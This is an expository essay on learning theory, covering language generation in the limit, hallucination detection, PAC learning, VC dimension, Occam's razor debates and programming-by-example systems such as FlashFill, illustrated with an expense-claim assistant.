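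The theorem requires that the sets fit on a list. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) gives a counterexample that combines two classes too large to list. Every set in the first class contains all the integers from some point upward, so a learner can eventually succeed by naming 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every set in the second contains all the negative integers, so the learner can name −1, −2, −3 and so on. But no learner can handle both classes together, because a hostile teacher can keep leaving out the large numbers that the learner names while showing the negative integers one by one.

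### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner has to give up breadth to be sure of validity. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that their learner is cautious because it can't generally identify the target, and that this caution may confine it to a very small part of the target.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, used the class of integers above to show that some loss of breadth is unavoidable. They required that if the examples stopped at any sufficiently late point, the learner could produce everything in the target that it hadn't yet seen, with only finitely many mistakes. Its planned output is what it would produce after the examples stopped. In the proof, the learner first sees 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because the target could be "from 0 upward", its planned output must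 at some point contain only finitely many negative numbers. The learner then sees −1, followed by more examples that fit "from −1 upward", until its planned output contains only finitely many numbers below −1. Repeating this with −2, −3 and so on shows the learner every integer, so the target is "all integers", but at the end of every stage the planned output leaves out infinitely many negative numbers.

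Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, proved that a learner can eventually be able to produce every unseen member of the target, and nothing else, exactly when the class is identifiable. This complete breadth is therefore possible only for classes where a learner could also eventually find the rule.

The task becomes somewhat easier if the learner may miss finitely many members. Consider the class containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer, which can be identified only if the learner is allowed two guesses. A learner can list the integers in a fixed order and plan to produce all of them except the first that hasn't yet appeared in the examples. Eventually its planned output contains nothing invalid and misses at most one number. But if the target is the set of all integers, the missing number keeps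 changing. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the set of planned outputs must also stop changing, the class has to be identifiable with a single guess. Even without that requirement, no learner can miss only finitely many members for every regular language.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that validity and complete breadth still conflict when the examples are random. If a class isn't identifiable, no generator in a broad family can achieve both. The family includes every system that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as large language models do. If the learner also receives examples marked as invalid, it can achieve both for any list of sets.

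These are demanding standards, since few users need every valid output. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth by the share of the target that the learner ever produces as examples keep arriving. The share is calculated over longer and longer stretches from the start of a fixed ordering of the target's members. On this measure, validity is always compatible with almost complete breadth. But if the stretches can begin anywhere, then for some classes every eventually valid learner leaves arbitrarily long stretches nearly empty. Tolerating errors does not always help, since *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a class for which no amount of invalid output increases breadth.

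The more favourable result depends on new examples that keep extending the learner's range. A firm that trains its assistant once on an old file is closer to Charikar and Pabbaraju's case, where the examples stop.

### Detecting invalid outputs

An auditor might want a program that checks whether the handbook's examples are valid. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees members of the target and can ask whether a generator would produce any given item. The detector must decide whether the generator ever produces anything outside the target, and must eventually settle on the right answer. They proved that a detector can do this for every generator exactly when the class of possible targets is identifiable.

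If a learner can identify the target, a detector can compare the generator's outputs with the learner's current guess, checking more items at each step. Conversely, if a detector exists, a learner can run it on each set in the list, as if that set were a generator's output, and guess the first set that fits the examples and that the detector accepts. If a wrong set earlier in the list lacks a member of the target, that member eventually appears among the examples and rules the set out. If the wrong set contains the whole target and more, the detector eventually rejects it.

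Labelled data makes detection possible for every list. The detector reports a problem as soon as it sees an item marked invalid that the generator would produce. If the generator has a fault, such an item eventually appears.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training on human feedback that marks errors. The theorem shows that negative examples carry information that correct ones can't always supply, but not how many a detector needs. It also doesn't rule out detectors that use other evidence, such as a receipt that doesn't match the claim, or checking particular generators. In the class of integers, for instance, a generator that produces only positive numbers is valid whichever set is the target.

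### Avoiding forbidden outputs

Valid examples can be unsuitable, for instance if a real claim in the handbook would reveal an employee's illness. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies learners that must avoid unsafe outputs and proves that identification under this requirement is impossible in its model.

Generation can fail too if the learner must recognise when nothing is allowed. Suppose the learner may name any integer that isn't forbidden, and it sees only examples of forbidden ones. The forbidden set is either all integers from −n upward, for some n, or all the integers, in which case the learner must eventually stop naming any. We show it 0, 1, 2 and so on until it names a negative number, which it must eventually do because the forbidden set might contain only the integers from 0 upward. We then show −1 and more positive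 integers until it names something below −1, and repeat this with −2, −3 and so on. Continuing this way, we show every integer, so all of them are forbidden, but the learner names integers infinitely often.

The difficulty disappears if the firm can supply an infinite set of outputs that it knows to be both valid and safe, because the assistant can then choose all its outputs from that set.

### How many examples generation needs

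If the list of sets is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a learner can always generate correctly after a fixed number of distinct examples. Identification has no such guarantee, as Johnson's point about deadlines showed. For instance, if the target is either all strings or all even-length strings, even-length examples never determine which it is, but a learner can correctly generate a new even-length string without seeing any examples.

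For infinite lists, Charikar and Pabbaraju found a learner for which the number of distinct examples needed depends on the target but not on the order of presentation. The learner relies on information about whether the overlaps between sets are finite, which no program can work out in general just by checking whether individual items belong to the sets.

The fixed number of examples for a finite list of candidate sets can be enormous. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap among the sets. Suppose employees submit bundles drawn from 20 numbered kinds of form, and the order of the forms matters. One rule allows each odd-numbered form at most once and requires each even-numbered form at least once. The other swaps odd and even. Each rule allows infinitely many bundles, but a bundle satisfies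 both only if it contains each form exactly once. A learner that has seen all 20! of these bundles, about 2.4 billion billion, can't name a new one that is valid under both rules.

For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidate sets, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. One construction by Arenas and colleagues has just four sets and needs more than 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ examples. For context-free languages, no program can calculate a sufficient number, even for two sets. Any program that halts after t steps can be turned into two languages with exactly 2ᵗ strings in common, so a way to calculate a sufficient number would also solve the halting problem.

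These numbers measure how late the last error can come, not how many errors there are. In the forms example, a learner can keep naming bundles that satisfy both rules until it has seen all of them. It has to guess only at that point, and the next new bundle reveals the rule. With k regular languages, a learner that names something common to all the remaining candidates whenever it can will get stuck on at most k − 1 different collections of examples, because each time it gets stuck, the next new example eliminates at least one candidate. The result of Arenas and colleagues is therefore a serious obstacle to guaranteeing that errors have ended, but a weaker reason to expect frequent errors.

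### Learning from one acceptable answer

Assistants usually have to respond to a particular request, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a similar case, in which the learner must complete a given prompt. Their proof assumes that every candidate set contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt, so the learner never has to work out whether a valid completion exists.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with several acceptable answers, where the learner sees only one answer to each. For example, an employee asks how to correct a rejected claim, and the file contains only the reply the manager chose from several suitable ones. The usual training method makes the demonstrated replies as probable as possible. This works if the manager's way of choosing among suitable replies is simple enough to learn, but the paper shows that it can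 fail otherwise. The paper assumes only that the standard for acceptable replies comes from a limited class. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of possible standards.

A weighting scheme shows how this is possible. The assistant gives each possible standard a weight of 1. For each question, it picks the reply allowed by standards with the greatest total weight, and then looks at the manager's reply. It deletes every standard that rules out the manager's reply, and doubles the weight of each remaining standard that rules out the assistant's reply.

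The assistant's reply has at least as much support as the manager's, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doubling adds. The total weight therefore never rises. The true standard accepts all the manager's replies, so it is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the assistant's reply is unacceptable. With 1,000 standards, the total starts at 1,000, so the true standard's weight can double at most nine times. The assistant therefore gives at most nine unacceptable replies, however many questions it answers, even though nobody tells it which replies were wrong.

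The standard "accept everything" can stay in the class because no demonstration ever contradicts it. This would be a problem for identifying the correct standard, but the assistant can still find acceptable replies.

### When imitation is enough

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator only has to stay within some infinite safe part of the target, while identification requires determining the target's complete boundary. Imitation is therefore most promising when the assistant can choose what to produce and any acceptable output will do, as with the handbook or the replies to employees.

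An assistant that approves or rejects claims doesn't have this freedom, because employees choose the cases. Suppose the earliest purchase in the file was made 30 days before a posting, and someone claims for one made 40 days before. The assistant can stay within the demonstrated range by passing the claim to the manager. That may be good enough if such claims are rare and she has time to review them. If the assistant has to decide alone, it needs to know her limit, and the paid claims may never show it.

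Narrow behaviour can also be unfair even when each output is valid. If the assistant pays ordinary claims immediately but refers every early purchase, employees who move abroad will wait longer for their money. The firm would see no incorrect payments in its records, so to detect the unfairness it would have to check which employees were waiting longer.

Imitation also depends on the demonstrations being correct. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Mehrotra and colleagues proved that when errors can continue for ever, generation remains possible for every list only if the fraction of wrong examples shrinks to zero. A manager who keeps approving one bad claim in a hundred doesn't meet this condition, however large the file becomes.

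## Counting the examples and using simplicity to choose a rule

An assistant that has to decide every claim can't keep to a safe set of examples, so the firm will want to know how many past decisions it takes to teach the policy. The theorems about identification in the limit don't give a number, because they put no limit on how long learning can take. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion that gives one, but it allows the learner to end up with a slightly wrong rule, and occasionally to fail because the file happened to be unrepresentative.

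### Probably approximately correct learning

In Valiant's model, claims arrive independently at random from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know, and each comes with the manager's correct decision. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the intended rule on one more claim from the same distribution. The firm chooses ε, the largest error it will accept, and δ, the largest risk it will accept of getting a rule with error above ε. A learner achieves *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct") if some number of examples, m, is enough to meet both targets, whichever rule in the class is the intended one and whatever the distribution.

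If the class H is finite and contains the intended rule, a short argument gives a sufficient number of examples, m. The learner can return any rule in H that fits all m examples. A rule is called bad if its error is more than ε.

1. A bad rule agrees with the manager on one random claim with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The claims are independent, so a bad rule agrees with her on all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
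3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole file is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
4. Taking logarithms, this is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

When no bad rule fits, every rule left in the version space has low error, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the formula gives these numbers:

| Rules the learner considers | How many there are | Claims that are enough |
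|---|---|---|
| Checklists with at most two requirements | 801 | 1,130 |
| All checklists over 20 features | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | about 2,660 |
| Programs of up to 1,000 bits | just under 2¹⁰⁰¹ | about 70,000 |
| Every possible rule | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | about 72.7 million |

A checklist that is wrong 1% of the time has about 2.5 chances in a trillion of agreeing with the manager on all 2,660 random claims. There are only 3.5 billion checklists, so it is unlikely that even one with that error rate will match the manager on every claim. The figure for programs comes from counting the strings of up to 1,000 bits, as *Lecture 6* (Juba and Basich, 2015) does for codes of any length. There are vastly more programs than checklists, but choosing a program takes only 26 times as many claims, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

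The number of claims required in the last row is greater than the 1,048,576 different claims possible. A tighter estimate would still be high, because a learner that allows every rule can only guess at claims it hasn't seen. If all claims are equally likely, it must see about 98% of them before its expected error falls to 1%.

The logarithm also means that irrelevant features add little to the number of claims needed. If the claim form had 10,000 yes/no features and the firm knew that the policy had at most two requirements, there would be about 200 million possible checklists, and 2,372 claims would be enough. That is roughly twice the number for 20 features. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) describes a learner that gets much of this benefit without knowing the number of requirements. It starts with the narrowest checklist that fits the approved claims. Then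 it repeatedly keeps the requirement that accounts for the most rejections not yet explained, and finally drops the rest. If the true policy has s requirements, this learner ends with at most about s·ln m.

All these figures are for a class that contains a rule matching every decision. If the manager makes mistakes, or her policy isn't a checklist, the learner can still pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest decisions on file. That rule is then guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best rule in the class, which may itself be poor. This guarantee also takes more examples. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, the number grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε takes four times as many claims.

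### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If the manager approves claims up to some limit, and the limit can be any amount, the class is infinite and the formula gives no answer. Limits are still easy to learn, because on 100 claims for different amounts, the possible limits produce only 101 different sets of decisions.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a general way to measure this in 1971. A class *shatters* a set of claims if its rules can produce every possible combination of decisions on them, and the *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Spending limits shatter a single claim for £40, because some limits allow it and others don't. They can't shatter two claims, such as £40 and £60, because no limit rejects the smaller and approves the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Adding a minimum amount raises it to 2, because a range can include both,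 either one or neither of two amounts, but can't include the outer two of three amounts without the middle one.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved that, ignoring computing time, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For VC dimension d, any learner that returns a consistent rule from the class needs at most the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε) examples. With the same tolerances as before, this bound is about 8,300 claims for learning a spending limit.

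A direct argument often gives a much smaller number than the general formula. Blumer and colleagues define a man of medium build by a range of weights and a range of heights, which form a rectangle on a chart. The learner draws the tightest rectangle around the examples of medium build. The proof places a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to contain a fraction ε/4 of the population. If the sample includes a man in every strip, the learned rectangle misses at most a fraction ε of the population. With m examples, the chance that some strip is empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ᵐ, so (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples are enough to make that chance at most δ. That comes to about 2,400, while the general formula gives 33,000. This learner also never classifies a man as medium who isn't, because its rectangle always lies inside the true one.

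VC dimension doesn't always follow the number of adjustable quantities in a rule. For example, a class of rules might approve an amount x when sin(αx) is positive, with α as the only adjustable number. If the amounts are suitably placed, a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any set of decisions about them, however many amounts there are. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, so no learner can PAC-learn it.

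### Occam algorithms

The firm may not know how complicated its manager's policy is, or therefore how large a class to allow. It could let the assistant consider all programs but require it to return a fairly short one. In 1987 Blumer and three colleagues proved that such learners succeed, and Kearns and Vazirani give a general version of the theorem.

The theorem assumes a fixed code in which every rule can be written as a string of bits. A rule's size is the length of the shortest string that represents it. An *Occam algorithm* receives m labelled examples of an intended rule c, each with n features. It returns a rule that fits all the examples and has size at most (n·size(c))^α·m^β, where α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1 are constants. This rule needn't be the shortest that fits, which is often infeasible to find.

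Requiring β to be below 1 rules out learning by rote. A table of all m examples takes about m(n + 1) bits and fits them perfectly, but gives no basis for deciding a new claim. The permitted length of the rule grows more slowly than the number of examples, so with enough examples the rule has to express m decisions in far fewer than m bits.

The proof reuses the argument for finite classes. Let L be the permitted length. Fewer than 2^(L+1) strings have L bits or fewer, so the learner is choosing from a finite class, whose extent depends on the number of examples but not on what they contain. It is therefore enough that

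m ≥ (1/ε)((L + 1)ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

L grows with m, but only in proportion to m^β, so the left side eventually overtakes the right. Ignoring constants, this happens when m exceeds both (1/ε)ln(1/δ) and ((n·size(c))^α/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

The exponent 1/(1 − β) grows without limit as β approaches 1. With ε and δ at 0.01, about 480,000 claims are enough if the assistant can guarantee a rule of at most 10√m bits, and the rule that explains them has fewer than 7,000 bits. If the assistant can guarantee only 10·m^(3/4) bits, the theorem still applies, but its guarantee takes about 230 billion claims, so it is not much use to the firm.

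### When learning requires compression

Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, proved a partial converse for classes that are *closed under exception lists*. In such a class, one can take any rule, reverse its decisions on a finite list of inputs, and efficiently write down the result as another rule in the class. These classes have an efficient PAC learner exactly when they have an Occam algorithm. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and programs are closed under exception lists, but checklists aren't, because a checklist with one exception usually isn't a checklist.

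Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, explains how the proof turns a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm. The Occam algorithm treats the file as the whole population and runs the PAC learner on random draws from it, with an error tolerance that shrinks slowly as the file grows. The learner's rule gets nearly every claim in the file right, and the algorithm adds the remaining claims to the rule as exceptions. With 10,000 claims and a tolerance of 1%, there would be at most 100 exceptions. If the tolerance shrinks at the right rate, both the learner's rule and the list of exceptions stay short relative to the file.

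In Board and Pitt's version, the complexity of the output could depend on δ, the accepted risk of failure. The usual definition of an Occam algorithm doesn't allow this dependence, and Keinath-Esmail removed it.

Board and Pitt interpret their result as showing that, for many classes, learning is equivalent to data compression. Their construction also shows that a rule can be short enough to satisfy the theorem without being the policy someone is trying to recover. One such rule is "Receipt attached and within budget, except for these 100 claims", which the manager would hardly recognise as her policy.

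### Shortness depends on the language

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. For a policy, that is the length of the shortest program that gives its decision on every claim. An interpreter lets a program in one general-purpose language run in another, so switching languages changes every object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. The choice of language therefore matters little for very complex objects.

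That fixed number can easily be thousands of bits, while the policies the firm is trying to tell apart may differ in length by only ten or twenty. The choice of language can therefore change which policy counts as simpler, as the choice of vocabulary did with "green" and "grue". A language could even be designed with a one-bit command for the grue-like policy that approves everything after 31 December.

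A refinement of the counting argument shows what a short code contributes. Instead of giving all rules the same share of the accepted risk δ, the firm can give a rule with an L-bit code a share of δ/2ᴸ. If no code is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the file has error at most

(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

On a file of 2,660 claims, this guarantees an error of at most 0.43% for a rule with a 10-bit code and 2.8% for one with a 100-bit code. If the two rules exchanged codes, they would exchange guarantees too, though the rules themselves would be unchanged. Giving a rule a short code is a bet, made in advance, that the rule will fit, and the firm gets a better guarantee if it does.

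The firm has to fix the code before it sees the file. Otherwise it could give a one-bit code to whichever rule happened to fit, and use the formula to certify that rule. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, discusses a version of this trick in which someone builds a class around a perfectly fitting curve after seeing the data. The guarantee describes the reliability of a procedure fixed before the data arrive, so it does not cover a class chosen afterwards. Even when the firm fixes the code in advance, the 99% is the success rate of the whole procedure, not the probability that this particular policy is accurate.

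### What the Occam theorem justifies

Kearns and Vazirani present the theorem as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, though only in a restricted setting. But the only fact about short rules that the proof uses is that there are few of them.

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi shows how little matters besides the number of rules considered. Suppose we number all possible rules in some order and, for a file of m claims, consider only those whose number is p raised to the power pᵖ, where p is a prime no larger than m. Most of these rules are extremely long programs. But with 1,000 claims there are only 168 of them, and if one fits the whole file, the usual argument guarantees with 99% confidence that its error is below 1%.

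Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), uses a similar point as an objection. He proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the most complex rules, but no more of them than an Occam algorithm would. Interpreted in the same way as the Occam theorem, his theorem would justify preferring complexity. On his reading, both learners succeed because they search a limited set guaranteed to contain an approximately correct rule. He argues that this guarantee rests on an unstated assumption about how similar the rules in the class are.

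Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the two learners aren't equivalent. If a rule can have infinitely many descriptions, there may be no most complex descriptions to choose. They also deny that Occam algorithms need the similarity assumption. The permitted length is always at least the size of the intended rule, so the learner can always consider that rule. Some other small set of rules might not include it. Shalizi's 168 rules almost certainly don't include the manager's policy or anything close to it, unless somebody already knew that her policy had a number of that strange form.

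Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks it unfair to call Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined, since both they and Occam algorithms depend on how one writes the rules down. That seems right, but the point about including the intended rule still holds. Rules have a shortest possible length but no longest one, so a learner that starts with short rules and gradually allows longer ones will reach any policy that has a finite description. It can do this without knowing anything else about the policy, although the number of claims it needs will depend on the description's length.

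Keinath-Esmail and Louis offer this only as a practical reason to search short rules first. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think a simpler rule is more likely to be true. They trace the point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility."

Sterkenburg defends a different kind of simplicity. He calls a class of rules simple if its VC dimension is low, because VC dimension doesn't change when someone rewrites the individual rules in another language. He argues that anyone who wants a guarantee that performance on the file indicates performance on new cases must either use a simple class or, with a richer one, give up some fit in exchange for simplicity.

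*Structural risk minimisation* is a method for making this exchange. Before seeing the data, the firm arranges a series of classes, usually from simple to complex. The learner then chooses the rule with the lowest sum of its share of mistakes on the file and a penalty that increases with the VC dimension of its class. A rule from a complex class is therefore chosen only if it fits the file noticeably better than rules from simpler classes.

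One objection is that this works only if the truth is simple. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for particular background facts, such as a belief that managers tend to have short policies. Sterkenburg answers that the method is a sensible gamble even for someone with no such belief. He takes 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the penalty in the guarantee is about half what it would be if the learner had searched the largest class directly. If the best rule appears only in the hundredth, the penalty is a few per cent larger than with a direct search. The firm can also tell if the gamble has failed, because the chosen rule will either make many mistakes on the file or come from one of the late classes.

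This is the most convincing defence of the three, partly because its conclusion is more modest. The firm still has to choose the series of classes, and the theory doesn't determine which series is right. Sterkenburg also leaves open how the argument applies to modern neural networks, which can learn well with extremely rich classes and no explicit penalty. The argument justifies simplicity as a means to accurate prediction. It gives the firm a reason to keep its checklists few, but when two checklists both fit the examples, it doesn't determine which one the manager meant.

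### Errors on the claims that matter

In some cases, a learner that predicts accurately enough must have found the exact rule. Suppose all 1,048,576 claims are equally likely. Every other checklist then disagrees with "receipt and within budget" on at least an eighth of them, so a learner whose error is below an eighth has found the intended rule. With ε = 1/8, the formula shows that 213 random claims are enough for 99% confidence.

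Real claims aren't spread so evenly. Suppose one in 10,000 otherwise acceptable claims is late. A policy that also requires claims to be on time then has an error of at most 0.01%, and it has a better than three-in-four chance of fitting a file of 2,660 claims. That is an excellent result by the PAC standard. But the late claims might come mainly from employees who have been in hospital, and the assistant would reject all of those claims.

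PAC learning measures how often a rule is wrong, regardless of how serious each mistake is. If large foreign purchases make up 0.5% of claims, a rule can be wrong about all of them and still meet a 1% error target. To guarantee 99% accuracy on those purchases, the firm could lower ε to 0.00005, which would take about 530,000 claims from the usual mix. It could instead collect 2,660 claims of that type and treat them as a separate learning problem, but it would have to know in advance which type of claim to worry about.

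### When the inputs change

Every guarantee so far is about how closely the learned rule matches the intended one on claims from the distribution that produced the file. None covers *distribution shift*, a change between the inputs a learner sees in training and those it meets in use. Sterkenburg lists the assumption of a stable distribution as one limitation of his argument.

Suppose a postal strike delays receipts, and 40% of otherwise acceptable claims now arrive late. Neither the manager's policy nor the assistant's has changed, but the assistant now rejects 40% of the claims it should approve. The original guarantee was correct, but it applied to conditions in which late claims hardly ever occurred.

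If no kind of claim becomes more than r times as common, a rule's error can grow at most r-fold. An error of 0.01% therefore stays at or below 1% unless some kind of claim becomes more than 100 times as common. In the strike, late claims became 4,000 times as common among otherwise acceptable claims.

No such limit applies to inputs that never occurred in training. If every claim in the file dates from before 31 December, the policy that approves everything afterwards has zero error on the training distribution. It would still pass if the firm demanded a smaller ε and collected millions more claims from before that date, and it would still approve every unreceipted claim in January.

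## Picking the intended program among the many that fit

When several rules fit the examples, an assistant still has to act on one of them. FlashFill, a feature Microsoft introduced in Excel 2013, makes this kind of choice for spreadsheets. A user types the result she wants next to the first entry in a column, and FlashFill finds a short program that produces this result and runs that program on the other entries. Researchers call this *programming by example*.

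FlashFill considers only programs in a small language for editing text. Gulwani and Jain's *Programming by Examples* describes a simplified version with three operations: writing a fixed piece of text, copying the part of the input between two positions, and joining pieces together. A program can specify a position by number or by the text around it, such as "just after the first comma". To turn "evan chang" into an email address, one program copies the text before the space, copies the text after it, and adds "@cs.colorado.edu".

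### One example, millions of programs

*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to extract the city from each address in a column. She types "Cambridge" next to the first address. The table shows what three programs that fit this example return for the next two addresses.

| Program | 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 | 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 |
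|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the fourth word or number | Cambridge | Los | Seattle |
| Copy the text between the first and second commas | Cambridge | Los Angeles | Seattle |
| Copy the text between the first and last commas | Cambridge | Los Angeles | Seattle |

The program that counts words gives the right answer for Seattle but the wrong one for Los Angeles. The two programs that use commas agree on every address in the user's column. They would give different results on an address with a third comma, such as "9 Elm St,Boston, MA, 02101", where copying up to the last comma gives "Boston, MA".

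FlashFill finds more than a million ways to extract "Cambridge" from that one address. Another user wants to put "Mr." before each name and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". More than ten million programs can produce that output, partly because the "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or a lower-case copy of the first letter of "Roger". A program that copies the letter turns the next name on the list, Simon, into "Ms. Simon".

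### Storing every program that fits

FlashFill keeps the whole version space, even when it is this large, by storing only one copy of each part that programs share. This method is called *version-space algebra*.

FlashFill saves space partly by storing independent choices separately. If there are 100 ways to describe where a copied piece starts and 100 ways to describe where it ends, they combine into 10,000 programs, but FlashFill stores only the 200 descriptions.

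It represents the ways of joining pieces as routes through the output. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, including the space, so there are ten positions before, between and after them. A link from one position to a later one holds every way of producing the text between them, so any route from the first position to the last produces the whole output. There are only 45 links, but they form 256 routes, and each route offers a choice of methods for every piece. Singh and Gulwani mention that structures of this kind can hold more than 10²⁰ programs.

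When the user gives a second example, FlashFill can build another structure and keep only the programs that belong to both. It can also find the highest-scoring program without listing them all, by working through the positions in order and keeping the best partial program for each. This requires that a program's score be built up from the scores of its pieces.

### Learning what people usually want

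FlashFill's first, hand-written ranking preferred the smallest and simplest program, which is often the wrong one. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be fixed text. But a user who turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser" wants the "M" to come from the name, so that Louis Johnson becomes "L.Johnson". A general preference for either fixed or copied letters would get one of these cases wrong.

Singh and Gulwani instead scored each program by a weighted sum of features, such as whether a piece of text is a capital letter, whether the pieces next to it are fixed, and how common a given way of describing a position is. They learned the weights from 175 real tasks from Excel's product team and help forums, each with five examples. A program counted as correct if it fitted all five examples and as incorrect if it fitted only some. Training adjusted the weights so that, for as many examples as possible,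 at least one correct program scored higher than every incorrect one.

In a trial on 123 tasks kept out of training, the learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. It succeeded from a single example on 91 tasks (74%), while the older ranking did so on none. The older ranking used all five available examples on 72 tasks, so its true average may be higher than 4.17. The test was also lenient on both rankings, since a program that fitted all five examples but failed on a sixth would still count as correct.

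One example can't separate the programs that fit it, so the improvement comes from the training tasks, which contain information about what Excel users tend to want. With only a fifth of the tasks used for training, the average was still 1.52 examples.

People use similar background knowledge. *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who turns "Missing page numbers, 1993" into "1993". Most people would guess that she wants the year. Copying the first number also works here, but it gives 64 for the next entry, "64-67, 1995". Copying the last number works for both entries, but it gives 27 for "2002 (1-27)".

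Natarajan and colleagues also show how a preference for short programs can fail. If a user turns "[CCC-0001" into "[CCC-0001]", the shortest program adds a bracket to the end of every entry, including those that already have one. With their learned ranking, one example was enough to find a working program on about 67% of tasks, compared with at most 44% for the simpler rankings they tested. Their ranking was competitive with the one in Microsoft's products, which had taken experts two years of work to tune.

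A ranking learned from many users can still be wrong for a particular one. Suppose a British user wants to extract the month from a column of dates and gives the example "04/04/2026" → "04". An American user who wants the month might give the same example. When the next date is "05/06/2026", the British user wants "06" and the American wants "05". No ranking based only on the example can be right for both, however much data it was learned from.

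### Why a richer language makes the choice harder

If FlashFill's language can't express the edit a user wants, no way of ranking programs will help, and the designers have to add operations. But new operations also increase the number of wrong programs that fit the examples.

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in tools that work from a logical specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The tool proposes a program that fits the examples it has. A checker then either proves that the program meets the specification or supplies an input on which it fails, and this input becomes a new example. The cycle repeats until a program passes or time runs out.

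Researchers gave five tools 180 tasks, each of which was to find a condition that holds throughout a loop in a computer program. They tried each task with six languages for writing the condition. The smallest language allowed only tests of whether numbers were equal, and the largest allowed any arithmetic on whole numbers. With larger languages, every tool failed on some tasks that it had solved with a smaller one. For example, when the researchers added multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 could not solve 21 such tasks within the 30-minute limit.

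A richer language can slow a tool down because there are more programs to search. In the tool that Padhi and colleagues examined most closely, this seems to explain the 67% of slowdowns in which the number of cycles stayed the same. In another 27%, the tool needed more cycles, which suggests *overfitting*, or repeatedly choosing programs that fitted the examples by accident. On one task, it needed 19 cycles with a language that could compare numbers and 88 with the full language.

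Padhi and colleagues also prove that the number of wrong programs that fit a given set of examples never falls when the language grows, because every program in the smaller language is also in the larger one. If the language can express every function, a learner may need to see every input, as with the unrestricted class of rules.

Their remedy is to run several copies of a tool at once, each with a different language, and accept the first program that passes the checker. This reduced the number of failures in all five tools. It is safe because the checker verifies the program, whichever language it came from. Overfitting mostly wastes time in these tools, but an Excel user has no such checker, so it can leave her with a column of wrong answers.

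### Language models as synthesisers

Language models can avoid the problem of missing operations by writing programs in Python, which can express any computation. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) shows a model turning "NY" into "New York" with a program that contains a list of American states. But too many Python programs fit an example to store them all, so the software samples some from the model and discards those that contradict the examples. The model's training on human code and text takes the place of a ranking, because it makes the model more likely to produce some programs than others.

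Li and Ellis fine-tuned a model for programming by example and tested it on a difficult set of text-editing tasks. Its chosen program was right on every held-out input for 82% of tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill. For 88% of tasks, at least one of the model's sampled programs was right. So in about 6% of tasks, the model produced a correct program but the software returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples. The advantage also depended on training the model on tasks similar to the test. A smaller version scored 76% with such training, but 59% when its training tasks came from an easier collection.

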